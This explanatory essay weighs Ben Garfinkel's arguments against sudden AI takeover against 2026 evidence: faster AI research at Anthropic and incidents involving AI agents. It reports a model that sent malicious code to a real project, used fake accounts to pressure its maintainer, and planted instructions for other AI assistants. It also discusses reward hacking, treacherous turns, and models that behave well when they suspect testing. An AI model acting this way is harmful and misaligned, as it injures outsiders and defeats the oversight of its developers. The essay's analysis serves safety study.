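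Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and people have to do 10 of those hours at their usual speed. If machines do the other 90 hours' work ten times faster, the project takes 19 hours, so it goes about five times faster. Even with infinitely fast machines, it would still take 10 hours, so it can go at most ten times faster unless people's share of the work is also sped up or automated. Automating that last tenth would therefore speed up the project far more than automating any earlier tenth. For this reason, we can learn little from a century of partial automation about what full automation would do.

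Thorstad thinks other bottlenecks would remain, including the supply of computing power and physical limits on chips. Under a summary of his paper by Riley Harris, a commenter argued that standard growth models still predict hyperbolic growth even when ideas get harder to find. This requires that AI can do most economically useful tasks and that extra output can be converted into more AI workers. The number of researchers would then depend on the size of the economy rather than the birth rate. Another commenter defended Thorstad, saying that his paper was about the intelligence of machines, not economic output, and that most economists doubt the more dramatic forecasts. This defense doesn't refute the first commenter's argument about growth, but that argument holds only if both conditions are met, and a shortage of chips or electricity could stop extra output from being converted into more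 AI workers.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

By late 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had provided direct evidence about the loop. The Next Web covered a company report in June under the title *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder's headline about the same report put the share at over 90%. In September, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

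The share of code is the weaker evidence about bottlenecks. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, analysed a rise in Anthropic's code output. As one reader explained his argument, if coding takes half of everyone's time and nothing can replace the other half, people could only get twice as much done even if coding took no time. Choosing what to try next is a better test, because one would expect humans to keep making that kind of judgement longest. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had compared Claude's choices with those of its researchers at difficult points in real projects. Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

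METR staff then spent eleven weeks at the company, where they examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on this index were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

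METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's own public figure had been a little lower. The company said in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of the same report. METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models might already have crossed the company's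 early warning threshold.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on the assessment, tries to infer from the doubling how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving at two to three times the old rate to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to around ten times. Anthropic staff informally reported about twelve times. Such reports can be too high. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically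 said AI tools made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times.

If Cotra is roughly right, labour limits research much less than it did. Researchers who work ten times faster have only doubled the pace of progress, because they still need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers had become so productive would buy them more computing power. In his model, algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. (This 0.55 is unrelated to Roodman's.) Ten times the labour therefore gives only about 3.5 times the progress if computing power stays the same, but ten times the progress if computing power also grows tenfold. Once Tadepalli counts the extra experiments, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI itself.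 METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation, but that does not rule out growth in the computing power used for experiments.

Garfinkel expected AI systems to help build other systems, not rework themselves. That fits what Anthropic is doing, since Claude helps people develop later versions of Claude. But progress sped up anyway, so the distinction is less reassuring than it seemed in 2021. It also sped up while people still led most of the research, which weakens the lesson Garfinkel drew from the twentieth century, at least for AI research. One year at one company is too little evidence to tell how long the faster pace will last, though. Cotra warns that if each gain speeds up the next, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Limited computing power and harder ideas could slow progress well before then.

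Faster AI research does not by itself mean faster growth in real GDP. METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, whereas most of the economy consists of work such as building houses, running hospitals and moving goods. Electric motors and computers took decades to change how people did such work. For the whole economy to speed up as AI research has, machines would have to take over much of that work too, which would require building the machines, power stations and chip factories.

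## Could a single AI system suddenly turn against people?

If AI research keeps getting faster, a company might build a system far more capable than it expected before it has time to test it. Harris put an extreme version of this worry to Garfinkel, taken from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In this scenario, several teams are improving their AI systems bit by bit when one team has an insight, or buys a lot of computing power or data, and its system leaps from the level of GPT-3 to that of a human or beyond. The system can then improve itself, because people can already improve AI systems and it is now at least as capable as they are. It soon becomes intelligent enough to overpower its makers and take over the world.

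Harris did not explain why the system would do this. Garfinkel had explained it in the 80,000 Hours interview, using a well-known thought experiment about an AI system whose only goal is to maximise a factory's paperclip output. Money, materials and political power would all help it make more paperclips, so it would have reason to seize them. It would also have reason to stop people from switching it off. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as gaining power. The thought experiment shows how a harmless-looking goal could turn out badly if a very capable system pursued it single-mindedly, and was not meant as a forecast.

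Garfinkel found the argument convincing when he first read it, but by 2018 he was publicly questioning the case for working on AI, in a talk that Wiblin says "created a stir". In the 2020 interview he separated two claims. The first, which he called the "brain in a box" scenario, borrowing Yudkowsky's phrase, is that a human-level system will appear abruptly in a world that AI has barely changed. The second is that such a system will then quickly become far more intelligent than any person. He thought writers had discussed the second at length and mostly assumed the first. He put the chance of a very large jump below 10%, and admitted that the number was somewhat made up.

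### Slow spread and uneven abilities

On the podcast, Garfinkel said he was sceptical for "boring reasons". New technologies normally take decades to transform an economy. Inventors built electric motors early in the nineteenth century, but motors did not become the main source of power in American factories until about the 1930s. Factory owners had built their workshops around a central steam engine, so they had to rearrange the floor and retrain the workers before motors were much use. Digital computers date from the middle of the twentieth century and made little difference to productivity figures before the 1990s. Garfinkel expected AI to run into similar practical problems in every industry.

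Harris suggested that poor communication had caused much of the delay, because the people who design, make and sell a product have to keep one another informed, and that a single AI system doing all those jobs could skip this. Garfinkel found this "interesting, but not persuasive". He accepted that such a system might move faster, but objected that Harris was assuming one system had already acquired every ability at once, which Garfinkel doubted.

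GPT-3 was some evidence for Harris's side, since it had gained many skills at roughly the same time from a single training process. But it was much better at some than others. It could write decent nonsense verse in the style of "Jabberwocky" but not usable computer code. Garfinkel also thought a model could never learn certain skills from web pages, such as setting a supermarket's prices, so developers would need other data and methods. He expected useful abilities to arrive at quite different times.

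AI systems' abilities have stayed uneven, but the order in which they developed is not very reassuring. GPT-3 was weak at coding, yet coding became one of the first kinds of skilled work that AI largely took over at the companies that build it. Garfinkel also took seriously his colleague Eric Drexler's suggestion that narrow, specialised systems might do most of the work in future, since they often outperform general ones. The leading companies have instead put most of their effort into general-purpose models.

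The history of electric motors is also less relevant to attacks than to ordinary business. A factory or hospital has to reorganise before it gets much out of a new technology, but a system that breaks into computers over the internet uses equipment people have already connected, and its victims don't have to adopt anything. To take over the world, though, the system would also need factories, supplies and power stations, and Garfinkel's point about slow adoption applies to those.

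### Small failures before large ones

Garfinkel thought gradual progress matters mainly because it gives people practice. If AI improves step by step, systems with slightly wrong goals should cause limited harm before anyone builds one that could cause a catastrophe, and developers can learn which remedies work. He compared this with climate change, which people have handled badly despite decades of warning. They would be much worse off if the climate had changed overnight. He also expected people to use earlier AI systems to check newer ones.

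His interviewer in 2020, Howie Lempel, raised the usual objection that a really intelligent system would know people would shut it down if they discovered its goals, so it would behave well until it was strong enough to resist. Researchers call this a treacherous turn. Garfinkel answered that AI systems that deceive people clumsily should appear before ones that do it skillfully. He mentioned a simulated robotic gripper that was supposed to learn to handle an object but instead learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only looked as if the gripper was touching the object. He thought that with millions of AI systems in use, somebody would notice such tricks long before they became dangerous.

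This is a good answer to the claim that there would be no warning. But catching the clumsy cases helps only if developers then remove the deception. If they train a system until they no longer see any tricks, they may have taught it either to be honest or to hide its tricks better, and the test results could look the same. Garfinkel also accepted that his answer gets weaker the more abruptly AI improves.

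Garfinkel said he would take a sudden jump more seriously if a comparison with human evolution held up. Few generations and perhaps few genetic mutations separate humans, who have been to the Moon, from ancestors who could make only the crudest tools. If AI developed in the same way, it might achieve little for a long time and then almost everything at once. He wanted someone to work out in detail whether the comparison holds, but had not found a published attempt longer than about a page.

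### Airplane windows and cleaning robots

In 2020, Garfinkel made two arguments about goals that did not come up on the podcast. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument relies on the idea that most possible goals lead to disaster if a system pursues them competently enough. Garfinkel replied that most possible ways of building an airplane leave at least one window open. A plane with 100 windows has about 10^30 combinations of open and closed windows, and only one has every window closed. Planes still fly with their windows closed because engineers don't choose a combination at random. So we can't infer much from the share of possible designs that are dangerous unless we also know which designs the development process is likely to produce.

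He thought the process would favour reasonable goals, because machine learning can teach behaviour that nobody knows how to specify. No programmer can write down exactly what makes a face recognisable, but a system can learn it from examples. It might learn what people want in the same way.

Garfinkel illustrated this with a house-cleaning robot. A robot rewarded only for reducing dust may throw away dusty valuables and rip open cushions to get at the dust inside, so nobody would want it in their home. To make a robot worth using, developers need a better way to convey what they want, perhaps by having it learn from people's reactions or from watching someone clean. Garfinkel concluded that giving a system good goals is usually part of making it useful. He therefore rejected the picture in which AI keeps getting more intelligent while safety researchers separately race to work out what goal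 to give it.

The argument works best where people can easily see bad results, as they can with a torn cushion or an open window. Garfinkel pointed to harder cases, such as an AI system that plans cities. It might work well enough for people to rely on it but make mistakes too subtle for them to spot. He called this an "unhappy valley". A reckless or malicious developer might also carry on with a system that any sensible person would abandon.

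### The exchange about GPT-10

Harris asked Garfinkel to imagine GPT-10, a distant successor to GPT-3. To predict text very well, it would need an increasingly detailed model of the world, which would eventually include GPT-10 itself. It might then work out how to take control of its own training. Garfinkel said he would never have guessed that people worried about this. If developers trained GPT-10 the way they had trained GPT-3, he expected it to produce text that would surprise nobody on a web page. It would produce words that led people to destroy the world only if one would expect to find those words on a web page.

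Harris answered by raising inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system pursues the goal its training rewarded or a different one that happened to score well. He compared training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for reproduction but produced people who care about many other things. Similarly, a neural network might not be trying to reduce its loss function, the score that training lowers.

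Garfinkel agreed that the two can differ. Suppose a system playing a video game earns points for opening a green box, which is always on the left, while a red box is always on the right. The system can get through training without mistakes whether it learns to open the green box or the left-hand box. If someone then swaps the boxes, it may well open the red one because it learned to go by position instead of colour.

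Garfinkel could not see how an error like that would make a text predictor deadly. He imagined a model producing the blueprint for a device that kills everyone, and asked what in the training would push it towards doing so. Harris suggested that the network might in some sense feel bad whenever training corrected it. Garfinkel didn't think that made sense, and compared training to a man with a stick who pushes the model's parameters around. Harris then asked whether consciousness mattered. Garfinkel doubted that inner experience could help explain what a machine does, though he thought it might matter whether a system represents itself and its own goals.

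Garfinkel made the stronger case about GPT-3, since Harris never described a mechanism. But about 15 minutes earlier, Garfinkel had mentioned an important limit on his argument. A model trained only to continue web pages produces the kind of thing people write. To do better than people, he said, it would need different training, with "some sort of feedback mechanism".

Companies now train AI agents partly in this way. An agent attempts a task, such as repairing a program, and if it succeeds, it gets a reward and training makes whatever it did more likely. The reward does not depend on whether anyone would have expected that behaviour or whether a person has ever done it. If the agent succeeds by cheating and the scoring doesn't catch it, training reinforces the cheating. Garfinkel's robotic gripper is an early example. So his main reason for not fearing GPT-10 does not apply to these agents.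 Training on rewards can teach a system to deceive people or ignore limits, although that is far from trying to take over the world.

### Whether Garfinkel attacked the right arguments

Søren Elverlin's *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* introduces 80 minutes of recorded criticism of the 2020 interview. He complained that several of the arguments Garfinkel criticised do not appear in *Superintelligence* or in the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson about sudden jumps in AI. Garfinkel had himself said that, as far as he remembered, *Superintelligence* contains no argument that a human-level system would appear abruptly. He was criticising an assumption he thought the book relied on, so the dispute is partly about whether it does.

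Elverlin also thought Lempel could have pressed Garfinkel harder at one point. Lempel had asked what would happen if narrow AI systems became very good at programming AI. Garfinkel replied that applied science involves many different tasks, from designing chips to building factories, and that AI would take them over a few at a time. This is a sensible answer about science as a whole, but Lempel had asked about programming AI, which takes fewer kinds of work. Lempel agreed afterwards that he should have pushed on this, and the speed-up at Anthropic has since made his question look like the right one.

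Garfinkel answered further questions online in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, where he wrote that he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling but still considered AI safety a high priority. A commenter thought he had been too harsh on the old arguments, which they saw as correct abstract claims that people had applied too directly to the real world. For example, a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, but we can't infer from this which goals real training will produce.

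Garfinkel largely accepted this. He said he had never thought the abstract claims about goals were false, only that they came nowhere near establishing a high level of risk. He was less willing to concede the claim about speed, because he thought a sudden, localised jump might not happen. He also saw some merit in the underlying intuition that if people build systems more powerful than themselves, even subtle differences in goals could be very bad and might be hard to rule out. That intuition does not require a sudden jump, so his best objections to Bostrom's scenario do not refute it.

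In the thread, Garfinkel and another researcher also disagreed about how opinion had changed. Garfinkel remembered that a few years earlier, many people concerned with the long-term future had expected human-level AI to arrive soon and suddenly, and he thought the mood had since become less gloomy. The other researcher remembered few individuals changing their minds and attributed more of the shift to newcomers. On the podcast, Garfinkel attributed the shift partly to systems like GPT-3, because having a real system to look at made the older, more abstract way of thinking seem a poor fit. It is hard to say whether GPT-3 has a goal at all, and nobody expects it to kill people to stop them from turning it off.

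### AI agents that broke the rules in 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, and the test ran without Anthropic's usual safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with planted instructions. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

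Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that explained the attack by restarting the task in a safe simulation from a summary of the model's earlier work. The researchers added to the summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. With about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they compared, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that real people would suffer.

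The incident weakens one of Garfinkel's reassurances. In 2020 he said that AI systems in conditions unlike their training tended to behave foolishly or at random, rather than competently pursuing the wrong thing, but Mythos 5 was competent. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they could not test this. If they are right, the failure is the same kind of error as opening the left-hand box. But the model was still working on the task people had given it, so the failure is more like the robot ripping up cushions than Bostrom's scenario.

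Garfinkel was right that smaller failures would come first and that people would respond to them. AISI tightened the security and monitoring of its tests. In September a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents, where METR's president gave evidence (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). The same month Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Garfinkel had expected developers to hold back systems that kept failing in worrying ways, and OpenAI did. However, the company found the problem only after it had built a highly capable model, so AI systems do not always develop good goals as they become more capable.

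Failures have been harder to notice than Garfinkel hoped. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error made this untrue. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a case from January, which staff found only in August. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious, which suggests that such cases are rare.

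Warning signs may also become harder to interpret as models improve. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing its targets were simulated, and a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept them. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in the simulated reruns, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was being tested. Garfinkel's case for gradual progress depends on people being able to distinguish a model that has improved from one that behaves well only when it thinks it is being watched.

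METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. It supports Garfinkel's view that no system so far could do what Bostrom described. But it counts against his hope that safety methods would improve alongside ability, because the protection that comes from limited ability disappears as models improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limit of its analysis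 the possibility that abilities and tendencies change suddenly as models get larger.

Garfinkel's broader view of how technology spreads still has support. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They also call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. The July incident is a good reason to prioritise resilience, since the maintainer of a small software project may have to deal with malicious code from an AI agent long before most organisations have learned how to use one.
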